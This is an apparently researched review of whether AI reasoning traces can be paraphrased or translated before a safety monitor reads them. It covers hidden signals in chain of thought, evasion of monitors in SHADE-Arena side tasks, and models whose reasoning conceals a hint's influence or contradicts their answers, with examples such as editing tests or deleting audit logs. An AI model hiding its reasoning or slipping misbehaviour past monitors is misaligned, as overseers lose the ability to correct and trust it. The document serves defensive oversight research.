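### How Anthropic uses the test

Anthropic has used Roger's method when assessing new models. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, have included a section on ruling out hidden content in reasoning since at least Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describe experiments close to Roger's original experiments.

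| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths traces | 10,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Paraphraser | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Test problems | MATH | AIME 2025 | Internal maths benchmark |
| Accuracy after training on paraphrases, compared with originals | Very close | Very similar | Very similar |

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had each retrained copy make 16 attempts at every problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses from its traces on maths tasks, and two months later it concluded the same about Mythos Preview. Because the test is expensive, both experiments used traces from models that had not finished training. Anthropic expected the finished models to give similar results, since most of the reinforcement learning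 was already done and any hidden reasoning would probably have emerged gradually.

The Opus 4.6 card also reveals a weakness in the 2025 experiment. Anthropic had updated the paraphrasing prompt, and the new paraphraser repeated large chunks of the original less often than Roger's had, so the 2025 paraphraser must have copied some long passages. Copying a passage preserves its meaning, but also any hidden signal. The new prompt therefore provides a better test for hidden signals, but the paraphraser rewords more text and so has more chances to change a claim. Anthropic reported accuracy for both models but no count of changed claims.

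That omission matters little for Anthropic's purpose. A careless paraphraser makes the training text worse, which should lower the accuracy of the copy trained on it. If the copy does just as well anyway, the case against hidden signals is, if anything, stronger. Anthropic can therefore draw a sound conclusion about the model from paraphrases that contain false statements. But an overseer who wants to use the same paraphraser to prepare traces for a monitor cannot assume its paraphrases are accurate.

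In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic warns that a model without hidden signals may still leave out things a monitor needs to know. It had already seen an example when it tested Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, an evaluation in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.6 showed no sign of hidden signals in the paraphrase test, but it mentioned the side task in its reasoning only 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Claude Opus 4.5.

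## Choosing how heavily to paraphrase

Overseers who paraphrase a model's reasoning have to decide how much of the wording to replace. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "I have not touched the grading script, but two tests still fail." A light paraphrase might read "I haven't changed the grading script, but two tests are still failing." A heavy one might read "Two checks remain unsuccessful, and the file that assigns marks is as I found it." Both are accurate. The heavy version leaves less room for a hidden signal in the wording, but the rewriter had to make more choices. One slip, such as writing "as I left it" instead of "as I found it", would suggest that the model had edited the file.

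### A light and a heavy prompt

Anwar and colleagues tried both approaches on short, model-written summaries of synthetic loan applications. They gave two prompts to the same paraphraser, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model.

The light prompt is adapted from the one Roger had used on maths traces. It tells the paraphraser to keep the original's structure, order and every detail, and to shorten nothing. The heavy prompt tells it to choose its own vocabulary and sentence boundaries, and to reorder the text wherever order doesn't affect meaning. The heavy prompt also requires it to keep every fact, hedge and nuance, and specifies that "roughly 37%" must come out as the same figure with the same uncertainty.

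The researchers used six groups of summaries, each with a different planted hidden signal. A model judge compared 100 summaries from each group with their paraphrases. It checked for changed figures, changed personal details, additions and omissions, then rated the content as preserved or degraded.

| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of adjacent words that were new | 27–54% | 68–84% |
| Length compared with the original | 0.97–1.14 times | 0.90–1.32 times |
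| Content preserved, all 600 summaries | 97% | 84% |
| Content preserved, by group | 94–100% | 76–88% |

The heavy paraphrase damaged between 12% and 24% of summaries, depending on the group, despite instructions to be completely accurate. The light paraphrase left the planted signal at least partly readable in five of the six groups.

Heavier rewriting did more damage overall, but the amount of new wording is a poor guide to how much damage a group had. In two of the groups, over 80% of the word pairs in the heavy paraphrases were new, yet the judge found damage in 24% of one group and 14% of the other. Length is no better a guide, since the paraphrases in the worst group were about a third longer than the originals, while those in the next worst were 9% shorter.

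Small rates of damage add up over a long text. The summaries that Anwar and colleagues print are all under about 200 words, and a reasoning trace could easily be as long as 20 of them. If each passage had the same independent chance of damage, the chance of at least one damaged passage would be:

light: 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

heavy: 1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%

Most of those passages would not contain a decisive sentence, but an overseer should expect a heavy paraphrase to do some damage to almost every long trace.

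### What the heavy paraphrases changed

Anwar and colleagues print 12 summaries whose heavy paraphrases the judge had marked as degraded. They contain these changes:

| Original | Heavy paraphrase | How the applicant now looks |
|---|---|---|
| Annual expenses of $18,742 | Monthly expenses of $18,742 | Much worse |
| 12 years in the job | "a decade and a half" | More settled |
| 9 years in the job | "a decade" | Slightly more settled |
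| "full-time" | "permanent" | More secure |
| Expenses of $71,190 against income of $50,671 | Costs exceed earnings | In deficit, but by an unknown amount |
| A paragraph on 16 years of full-time work | Missing | Less settled |

The swap probably happened because "full-time" and "permanent" often describe the same job, but a full-time job can be temporary. A coding model's trace has many phrases that could be changed in the same way. For example, "read-only access" could become "limited access", and the paraphrase would no longer show the monitor that the model couldn't have changed the file.

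None of the 12 paraphrases reverses a negation, and some hardly change the meaning. In one, the main difference is that dollar amounts are written in words instead of numerals. Anwar and colleagues also list a change from "$11,457" to "more than $11,000" as an error, but the printed original and paraphrase each contain both figures. The judge was instructed to check whether figures were preserved exactly, so it may have marked some harmless rewording as damage. It could also have missed real errors, because it was the same base model as the paraphraser and may share its blind spots. The 16% is best read as a rough measure of changes to content, not as an estimate of how often heavy paraphrasing reverses a statement.

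### An average that hides a lean

In a second check, which did not use the judge, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to read a loan summary and accept or reject the application. They ran the model on 2,000 summaries with no planted signals, and then on paraphrases of those summaries.

| Summaries | Overall accuracy | Loans to accept | Loans to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
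| Light paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

The reader's overall accuracy was nearly the same with either paraphrase, and a clear difference appears only when the loans are split by the correct decision. The light paraphrase lowered accuracy by a point or two on each kind of loan. The heavy one lowered it by 8 points on loans that should be rejected and raised it by 3 on loans that should be accepted. The standard errors are 1 to 2 points, so the gain could be chance, but the loss is less likely to be.

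The two changes partly cancel in average accuracy. Out of 1,000 applications that should be accepted and 1,000 that should be rejected, the heavy paraphrase would lose 80 correct rejections and add 30 correct acceptances, a net loss of 50 correct decisions in 2,000. The reader would also accept 1,150 applications instead of 1,040. Accepting more applications raises accuracy on those that should be accepted even if the reader understands them no better, since a reader that accepted every application would get all of those right.

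The lean is probably stronger than the table suggests. In this data, an applicant's finances agree with the recorded decision only about 70% of the time, so even a perfect reader of an ordinary summary would be right about 70% of the time. Let *a* be the share of financially sound applicants that the reader accepts, and *b* the share of unsound ones. If the mismatch is the same for both decisions, and the reader goes by finances alone, then:

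accuracy on loans to accept = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*

error rate on loans to reject = 0.3*a* + 0.7*b*

With the original summaries, these were 71% and 33%, which gives *a* ≈ 99% and *b* ≈ 5%. With the heavy paraphrases, they were 74% and 41%, which gives *a* ≈ 99% and *b* ≈ 16%. On these assumptions, the reader accepted sound applicants at about the same rate as before but accepted about three times as many unsound ones. Its apparent improvement on loans to accept came from unsound applicants whom the data recorded as accepted. Anwar and colleagues do not report this calculation. Each value of *b* could be off by about 4 points because the accuracy figures are estimates.

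It is less clear why the reader leaned towards acceptance. Anwar and colleagues blame vague language for removing mention of the high expenses and negative cash flow that should lead to rejection. Their printed examples only partly support this. In seven of the 12, the applicant spends more than they earn, and the heavy paraphrase still makes this clear every time.

An unfamiliar style might explain part of the lean, since heavy paraphrases read unlike the summaries the reader had learned from. In another test, researchers gave the same reader summaries that were longer and more hedged than those it had learned from, and it tended to accept applicants regardless of their finances. Its accuracy was 48%, but rose to 65% when they had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding. Overseers who find a similar lean need to know the cause, because lost content calls for a lighter paraphrase,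 while an unfamiliar style might only require adjusting the monitor.

Passing a trace that contains misbehaviour is the monitor's equivalent of accepting a bad loan. Warning signs in a trace tend to be specific, like the figures in a loan summary. A paraphraser might replace "I deleted 40 rows from the audit log", which is alarming, with "I tidied up some records", which is not.

This lean is even harder to see in average accuracy when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that 20 traces in 1,000 contain misbehaviour. A monitor reading the originals catches 18 of the 20 and raises 49 false alarms, for an accuracy of 94.9%. Reading heavy paraphrases, it catches 15 and raises 39 false alarms. Its accuracy rises to 95.6%, so an overseer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the paraphrase had helped, even though the monitor now misses five cases instead of two.

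### Light edits can reverse meaning too

A paraphrase can keep most of the words and still lose the meaning. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing how reliably language models reason, gives the example that "My car has four wheels" implies the speaker owns a car, but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not, because the vehicle could be a quad bike. Similarly, changing "the production database" to "the database" in a trace would remove the reason for alarm.

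A light edit can also silently reverse a claim. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept "do not" but swapped the benefits and drawbacks, so a check that counted negatives would have missed the reversal. The edited sentence still concludes that America is not ready, so an attentive reader might notice the contradiction.

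Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the students had. This matters for reasoning traces because a pronoun is often the only sign of who did something. "I disabled the alert" and "the alert was disabled" can describe the same event, but only the first shows that the model did it.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found that the models' revisions moved essays in a common direction, towards support for self-driving cars, while human revisions moved them in varied directions. When the models made general revisions, positive words increased by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. The models were revising human essays and also saw an expert's suggestions for improving them, so these figures don't predict what a paraphraser would do to a trace. But a monitor might well be less likely to flag a trace that a rewriter had made more upbeat.

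The light prompt for the loan summaries also has a weakness, because it tells the paraphraser to mark any change of course with a simple sentence like "this is wrong". If Roger's original prompt had the same rule, that almost certainly explains why Roger's paraphrases presented results as wrong when the model was only checking them. Loan summaries don't change course, so the rule didn't apply to them, and the 97% is little evidence of how accurately the same prompt would paraphrase a trace.

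### How often models reverse a position

Loan summaries are mostly facts and figures. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien et al., October 2026) provides better evidence about statements that take a side, though its task was not paraphrasing. It measured how often a position is preserved when one model call writes an argument for it and another reads the argument.

They used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and nine language models. Each model received a proposition and one of five positions, from "Agree strongly" through "Neutral" to "Disagree strongly", and wrote an argument of up to 100 words. In a separate call, the same model received only the proposition and the argument, and chose which of the five positions the argument took. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination.

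With the standard prompts, the nine models preserved the exact position between 44% and 69% of the time. Much of the change was in strength, as when "Agree" came back as "Agree strongly". Complete reversals between agreeing and disagreeing were rarer, ranging from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 18% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-5.4 at 1.8%. Excluding neutral arguments, which have no side to reverse, raises these rates to 0.6%, 22.5% and 2.3%.

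Each model's reversals leaned one way, as the loan decisions had. GPT-5.4 reversed 7.6% of the arguments that should have agreed, but only 0.1% of those that should have disagreed. Llama 4 Maverick leaned the other way on strong positions, reversing 34% of the arguments that should have strongly disagreed and 0.1% of those that should have strongly agreed. Because the direction depends on the model, overseers can't assume that a new rewriter will lean the same way as the last.

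Liu and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5.4 to check its work at both stages and revise anything that didn't match.

| GPT-5.4's instructions | Exact position preserved | "Agree" reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59% | 8% |
| Check and revise | 61% | 19% |
| Check and revise as an impartial reviewer | 64% | 25% |
| Same, with medium reasoning effort | 78% | 1% |

Telling the model to check its work raised the average but tripled the reversals of "Agree". Those reversals nearly disappeared only when the model could reason at more length. This is a good reason to let a rewriter reason before it writes, and to count reversals separately when testing any change to its prompt.

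A small human study helps show where the errors arose. Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether "the use of AI should be abandoned". The majority judged that all 20 arguments meant to agree with this proposition disagreed with it, so the errors there were in the writing. One began with the fluent, sensible claim that "AI should not be abandoned", the opposite of what the model had to argue. The 20 arguments meant to disagree mildly were accurate, but GPT-5.4 misread them all as disagreeing strongly. The study covered only one proposition, so it can't show how common either kind of error is.

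Liu and colleagues noticed in reading the arguments that models sometimes mishandled reasoning with several negatives, for example when arguing against a proposition that itself contained one. Reversals also often coincided with words like "ban" in the proposition, and models sometimes mistook cautious support for opposition. The researchers describe these as impressions and give no counts. But traces about rules and permissions often contain such language. A monitor needs to correctly read sentences like "I don't think the ban on editing tests applies here", which combines a negative, a prohibition and a hedge.

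Writing an argument from a one-word position gives a model far more freedom than paraphrasing an existing sentence, so none of these rates is a valid estimate of how often a paraphraser reverses statements in a trace. A paraphraser should make fewer reversals because it has the original text to work from.

### Which paraphrase to use

A monitor that can read the original trace should have the original, because even a light paraphrase adds errors. If the monitor needs a paraphrase to follow the trace, overseers should start with a light one. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) supports this preference, finding that language models were good at changing words and simple syntax but weaker at deeper restructuring.

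Heavy paraphrasing makes more sense when the model has to continue from the paraphrased text, because the aim there is to disrupt hidden signals. The monitor should then see both what the model originally wrote and the paraphrase it went on to act on.

A heavy paraphrase can preserve the content. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-generated ideas, paraphrased outlines of long documents so heavily that the paraphrases shared under 1% of their five-word sequences with the documents. An automatic similarity score still matched 99.2% of outline items to their own paraphrases. This suggests that the paraphrases kept the subject matter, but a paraphrase that reversed an item's meaning could still resemble that item more than any other.

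The prompt should name the features that must survive, although the heavy loan prompt shows that naming them isn't enough. The paraphrasing prompt in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) instructs the model to preserve the strength and scope of claims and to keep uncertain statements equally uncertain. For a reasoning trace, overseers could add any other features their monitor's verdict depends on. They should also remove any rule that supplies stock phrases for hesitation.

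Negatives need more care. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a paraphraser instructed to avoid negations when rewording test questions. The same instruction could backfire on a reasoning trace, because the paraphraser would have to recast every existing "not" as a positive statement and might reverse the meaning of some. It seems safer to forbid new negatives and keep existing ones in place, though nobody has compared the two instructions on reasoning traces.

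Overseers can compare more than two strengths of paraphrase. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that paraphrases real traces at an adjustable strength and measures how likely the model is to give the same answer. The same approach would work for measuring whether a monitor still reaches the right verdict. Overseers could paraphrase a set of traces with known verdicts at several strengths, then count the misses and false alarms at each. The heaviest setting they can accept is the last one before misses start to rise, even if overall accuracy holds steady at heavier settings.

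## Choosing whether to translate reasoning before monitoring it

When a reasoning trace is in a foreign language, overseers often don't know whether a monitor can read the original well enough. Most language models handle dozens of languages, but they handle some much better than others. Suppose a model helps Swahili-speaking staff manage a company's files, and its monitor works best in English. Overseers have three options.

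| Arrangement | What can go wrong | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the Swahili trace | It misunderstands the trace and gives the wrong verdict | A Swahili speaker who checks its verdicts |
| The model reasons in English | It misreads the Swahili request, or drifts into another language | Users, if the answers get worse; a language detector, if the model drifts |
| A rewriter translates the trace | The translation reverses a decisive sentence | Only someone who compares the translation with the original |

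Nobody seems to have given a monitor the same reasoning traces in the original and in translation and checked which verdicts were right. The available evidence is indirect and comes from content moderation and from tests of how well models solve problems in different languages.

### Letting the monitor read the original

Guard models are language models trained to flag harmful text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested how well several of them could tell implicit hate from harmless text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English and 0.77 in Mandarin, and the larger of two Qwen guards scored 0.84 and 0.80. Native speakers who labelled the same cases also did worse in Mandarin (0.85, against 0.99 in English), so the Mandarin cases may have been harder.

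The kind of error can also change with the language. With one fixed threshold, a toxicity classifier tended to miss hateful text in some languages and raise false alarms in others. Overseers who set a monitor's threshold on English traces should therefore check it again in every other language they use.

That check needs people who can read the language, or another translation. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared guard models with human judgements of responses to 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen Guard agreed with the annotators on every Korean case but on only 70% of the Swahili ones. The annotators read the Swahili responses in Korean translations by GPT-5, so each of the 15 disagreements could be due to an error by Qwen Guard or an error in translation.

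### Making the model reason in English

Many models already reason in English when the question is in another language, sometimes against instructions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested eight open models on general-knowledge questions in 15 languages and on maths problems in 11. They tried to make the models reason in the language of the question, either by instructing them to or by writing the first sentence of the trace in that language and letting the model continue.

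The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B on the general-knowledge questions.

| Language | Told to use it: sentences in that language | Accuracy | Trace started in it: sentences in that language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 77% | 96% | 71% |
| Chinese | 67% | 71% | 90% | 70% |
| French | 1% | 72% | 94% | 64% |
| Bengali | 0% | 69% | 91% | 52% |
| Swahili | 2% | 48% | 96% | 24% |
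| Yoruba | 7% | 42% | 91% | 20% |

The model wrote almost nothing in Swahili when told to think in it. When its trace began in Swahili, it continued in Swahili, but its accuracy fell to about chance level on four-option questions. The method itself caused some of the losses, because accuracy also fell by 6 points in English, where the language of the trace didn't change. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, went from writing 5% of its sentences in French to 97%, with no loss of accuracy.

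Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, separated two possible causes of such losses: misunderstanding the question and reasoning badly in the language. They gave models competition maths problems in nine languages and had them reason either in English or in the language of the problem. These are the average scores for the two largest models:

| Model | English problem, English reasoning | Translated problem, English reasoning | Translated problem, reasoning in the same language |
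|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 69.7% | 65.5% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.3% | 52.6% | 24.2% |

Reading the problem in another language lowered scores by about 4 points, and reasoning in that language lowered them by another 41 and 28. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 28.8 points lower on average when it reasoned in a language other than English.

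Barua and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the trace strayed too far from the required language, which lowers some scores. The 70B model scored only 6% in Japanese, but three-quarters of its Japanese traces failed the language check, often because it switched to Chinese. Most of its answers after switching were wrong anyway. The gap was much smaller on general questions that needed less reasoning, and the 32B model did slightly better on those when it reasoned in Chinese or French. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

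For long, difficult tasks, English reasoning can suit both the user and the overseer. The trace no longer needs translating, but the model can still reverse the meaning of the user's request. If a user writes "don't delete the backups" in Swahili and the model understands "delete the backups", its English trace will accurately reflect what the model understood. To a monitor that reads only the trace, the model will appear to be following instructions. Overseers therefore need to check the user's message as well, and a translation of one short message is easier to check than a translation of a long trace.

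A second possible drawback of reasoning in English is that the trace may have less influence on what the model does, though the evidence for this is weak. Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of maths traces and had the models give their final answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B repeated the false number in 12% of English cases and in 40% to 61% of cases in other languages. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models rely more on the trace outside English. But a model that ignores a false number may have worked out the right one from the trace's earlier steps. The pattern also varied between models. The 70B Llama model repeated the false number more often in English (24%) than in Chinese (7%), and the two Qwen3 models rarely repeated it in any language.

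### Translating the trace first

Some moderation systems already translate text before judging it. *X-Guard* (2025) describes one that translates users' messages from 132 languages into English. Its developers gave the translation model extra training because they suspected it had seen little harmful text and might misunderstand such text. A translator of reasoning traces could have the same weakness and would then do worst on the passages that matter most for monitoring.

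A language model used as a translator may also refuse to translate harmful text, though a refusal is at least easy to notice. *CultureGuard* (2025) used a conventional translation service partly to avoid such refusals.

They also checked for translations that changed a verdict by translating English text into another language and back, then keeping only the samples that a guard model labelled the same way before and after. The guard only had to read English because the original text was English. Overseers with a Swahili trace would have to compare two Swahili texts, so they would need a monitor that reads Swahili well. They could instead use the check to test a translator on English traces, though it would still miss a reversal that the second translation happened to undo.

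Another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments comes closest to directly comparing originals and translations. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had written in 11 languages for 250 school maths problems, gave the model each problem again with one of these traces, and had it answer immediately. They then repeated the test using Google Translate's English versions of the traces. The table shows the accuracy when the question was in English.

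| Language of the trace | Original trace | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 85% |
| Chinese | 87% | 86% |
| French | 79% | 80% |
| Japanese | 76% | 73% |
| Telugu | 41% | 37% |
| Swahili | 33% | 35% |

Translation changed accuracy by no more than 4 points in any language, which could be due to chance with 250 problems. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model usually made better use of Swahili and Telugu traces once they were translated into English. Their results support this for Swahili traces, where accuracy rose or stayed the same for every question language. But translating the Telugu traces lowered accuracy for 10 of the 11 question languages.

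These results show that translation preserved most of what the model needed to answer, but they are much weaker evidence that it preserves what a monitor would need. A translator can copy the numbers in a maths trace unchanged, and numerals alone were enough to find the answers in the garbled-words test.

The Telugu and Swahili traces led to poor answers both before and after translation, so much of their reasoning was probably bad to begin with. A good translator might turn muddled Swahili into clear English, and the monitor could then read a definite plan into confused reasoning.

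### Why good training data can contain mistranslations

Translated traces can also work well as training material. Barua and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 1,000 English traces by DeepSeek-R1 into nine languages. For comparison, they had DeepSeek-R1 write traces directly in each language. They then trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of traces and tested it in the language of that set.

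Averaged over two maths benchmarks and one general one, the copies trained on translations scored 24.2 points higher in Chinese, 9.2 higher in French and 1 to 4 higher in most other languages. Marathi was the only exception. In languages with less training data, training on 1,000 translated traces was also competitive with training on 20,000 English ones.

The translations were not necessarily accurate sentence by sentence. They were compared with traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written in languages it may reason in less well, so a translation of sound reasoning could do better even with some errors. The translator was also told to copy all mathematical notation and code unchanged, which protected the calculations.

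Training also tolerates scattered errors, as Roger's word-deletion experiment showed, but a monitor reads one trace at a time, so it can't average out errors across traces.

Barua and colleagues checked their translations with quality estimation, which scores a translation using only the source and the output. Gemini's average scores ranged from 0.53 in Marathi to 0.63 in Japanese, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They used the scores to choose between translators, and Gemini scored highest in every language. But an average over whole paragraphs can't show whether any particular sentence kept its meaning. They also translated from English into other languages, whereas an overseer whose monitor reads English needs translation into English.

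### Reasoning that misreports its own causes

Even a perfect translation can mislead a monitor if the original trace is misleading. *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, by Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, tested for this in 13 languages with 16 models by adding misleading hints to multiple-choice questions. In the paper's examples, the right answer is A and the hint points to C. A simple hint does this directly. A complex one tells the model to number the options from 0 to 3 and calculate (K + Q) mod 4, without explaining what K and Q are.

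When models chose the hinted answer, the researchers found that, on average, 95.9% of their traces did not honestly reveal that the hint was the cause. In one example, Qwen3-32B worked through a chemistry question correctly and reached A. It then considered the hint, made up a reason for setting K and Q to 1, got 2, and answered C. In another, GPT-OSS-120B dismissed the hint as nonsense and concluded in its trace that the answer was A, but its final output gave C.

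Comparing the second trace's conclusion with the final answer would expose the problem, and even a monitor with a poor grasp of the language could do this. A perfect translation would not help, because it would also conclude that the answer was A. The worst failures were in languages with little training data, but most combinations of model and language were close to the maximum rate, so making the model reason in English would not be a reliable solution either.

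The 95.9% covers only cases where the model chose the hinted answer, so it is not the share of all traces that were misleading. It is also not the share that would fool a monitor. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was applying the hint, and only its justification for the values was false. Onyame and colleagues attribute 67% of failures to made-up procedures like this one, and a monitor that only had to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer might get many of them right.

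Some models may have chosen C through an ordinary mistake rather than because of the hint. They would have no influence to report, but the test could still count their traces as unfaithful. This matters most for the complex hints. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models and found that they followed hints requiring computation at close to the baseline rate. They followed simple hints well above that rate without admitting it. Onyame and colleagues also found that fewer models chose C when the hint was complex. The evidence that models conceal the influence of a hint is therefore stronger for simple hints.

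### Traces that mix languages

A single trace can contain several languages, sometimes within one sentence. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview mixed Chinese and English in 77% of its responses to Chinese maths problems, averaging seven switches per problem. It did so in under 1% of its responses to the same problems in English.

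Some switches were for precision. In a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model used the English word "undefined" because one Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless" and another can mean "not yet defined". In other sentences, the model wrote "maybe" or "wait a minute" in English and continued in Chinese. It sometimes switched completely to English when it was stuck or suspected an error.

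A translator could easily mishandle these expressions of doubt. If it dropped a stray "maybe" as noise, "maybe I need to edit the test" would become "I need to edit the test". The translator's instructions should therefore tell it to keep words that are already in the monitor's language. Keeping them also lets the monitor read a few phrases as the model wrote them.

Stopping a model from mixing languages can make it less accurate. When Li and colleagues restricted QwQ to Chinese, its accuracy on a set of Chinese maths problems fell by 5.6 points, but it did better on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. *x1* (2026) found that more mixing was associated with slightly better results.

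Developers can also mix languages deliberately. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models to reason in English but keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. In most cases, these models did better than models that reasoned in one language. Mixing could also help overseers, since a monitor that reads English could follow the argument and a Korean speaker could check the user's exact words in the trace.

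An unexpected switch of language can be a warning sign. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model score traces for legibility from 0 to 4. A trace entirely in a different language from the question scores 0, even if it contains every step of the reasoning, because the researchers think a monitor should flag unexpected switching. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese in their tests. Translating everything into English hides such a switch from the monitor unless the translation marks where it happened.

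There is even less evidence on unusual vocabulary. Emmons and colleagues had Gemini rewrite clear traces in the strange style that some earlier models had used, and the legibility scores fell sharply. They did not test translating such traces. A translator that guessed at the strange words could produce ordinary English that scored well for legibility even if the guesses were wrong. Overseers should therefore score the original before translating it, using a rubric that doesn't automatically give foreign-language text a 0.

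## Estimating how often translation reverses meaning

Before relying on a translated trace, overseers need to know roughly how often the translator reverses a statement. Nobody seems to have counted silent reversals in translated model reasoning. The nearest evidence, including every rate below, comes from machine translation of news, exam questions and, in one case, ancient medical texts. Most of these rates count other errors along with reversals.

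### How a translation loses a negative

Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, examined the systems teams entered in WMT's 2018 and 2019 news translation tasks. Those systems are long out of date, but the paper's examples show how a fluent translation can go wrong. The researchers describe four kinds of negation error.

| Error | Correct translation | System's translation |
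|---|---|---|
| Negation dropped | If you can't take heat from voters, don't run for office | If you can't take criticism from voters, "you're a candidate for state duty" |
| Meaning reversed | A lawyer asks for the reversal of a not-guilty verdict | The lawyer asks for the conviction to be lifted |
| Wrong part negated | "The reason is not the Last Judgment" | "The last judgment is not the reason" |
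| Negated thing mistranslated | No exchange of personal data took place | No exchange of personnel took place |

The first two errors are inversions. The second is harder to spot because in both versions a lawyer asks a court to undo its decision, and only the decision changes, from acquittal to conviction. The other two errors change what the sentence is about but leave a negative in place, so a count of negation errors will be higher than a count of inversions.

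Hossain and colleagues compared the systems' English output with human translations for five languages. They counted how many sentences with a negative in the human translation had a glaring error related to it in the systems' output.

| Language | How it usually expresses "not" | Sentences checked | With a negation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | A syllable inside the verb | 460 | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian | A prefix on the verb | 164 | 11.0% |
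| Russian | A separate word | 218 | 8.3% |
| German | A separate word | 281 | 7.5% |
| Finnish | A separate verb | 185 | 2.7% |

The researchers think negatives are easier to translate when they are easy to see. In the Turkish for "I have not forgotten you", the only sign of "not" is the syllable *ma* in the middle of the verb. Finnish has a special verb for "not", and 175 of the 185 Finnish sentences contained that verb or another obvious negative. Word choice also mattered within a language. Only one of 46 German sentences with *kein* ("no" or "not a") led to an error, while errors were most likely when *nicht* ("not") modified a verb.

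These rates include all four kinds of error. The researchers say outright contradictions were rare, but they don't say how rare. They looked only at sentences that should have had a negative, so the rates leave out cases where a system added a "not" to an affirmative sentence, which is the error that can hide a plan to cheat.

The paper's more dramatic figures come from quality scores for 17 translation directions. The best Turkish-to-English system of 2018 averaged 69% lower on sentences with negation than it did overall, but the drop was only from 0.045 to 0.014, on a scale where 1 is a standard deviation of the raters' scores. The percentage is large because the overall average was close to zero, and it is weak evidence of how many sentences had their meaning reversed. For translations into English from Finnish, Chinese and Kazakh, the best systems scored higher on sentences with negation.

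### A test of six current models

In October 2026, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues published a more direct test of polarity, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. They used six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters.

They started with 1,012 sentences from FLORES-200, a test set of the same sentences in many languages. They had one model write a version of each suitable sentence with the opposite polarity, so that "Schneider testified via videolink" became "Schneider did not testify via videolink". A second model, GPT-5.6-Terra, checked the results, and 216 sentences passed every check in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The six models translated them, and GPT-5.6-Terra judged whether the main clause of each translation was affirmative or negated.

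Every model preserved polarity in at least 97% of translations from English and at least 93% of translations into English. The models did slightly worse on negated sentences than on affirmative ones.

The 3% and 7% failure rates are upper limits on the share of main clauses that were reversed, assuming that the judge was right. Nguyen and colleagues also counted a main clause as a failure if the judge labelled it "missing", because the model had left it out, refused, or answered in the wrong language, or "unclear", because the reader couldn't tell what the negative applied to. A reader would notice many of these failures, so they aren't silent inversions. The researchers don't report how many failures were of each kind.

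The test could also miss inversions. The judge looked only at the main clause, so it would have passed a translation of "The build succeeded because I did not run the failing test" that dropped the "not". It would also have passed a translation that changed "before" to "after" outside the main clause.

The sentences were also easier than most. The researchers excluded any sentence that relied on "never" or "nothing", any built around verbs like "think", "believe" and "seem", and any whose negated version was ambiguous in a way that might translate differently across languages. Only about a fifth of the original sentences remained. This suited their study of how models represent a plain "not", but it makes the results a best case for text with more complicated negatives.

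### When "unclear" looks like an error

Nguyen and colleagues also had the models translate very short sentences, such as "He is not happy with the price", and checked polarity with fixed rules that looked for a word like "not". The models seemed to do well in every language except Chinese, where they appeared to lose the negative in 4% to 12% of sentences, depending on the model.

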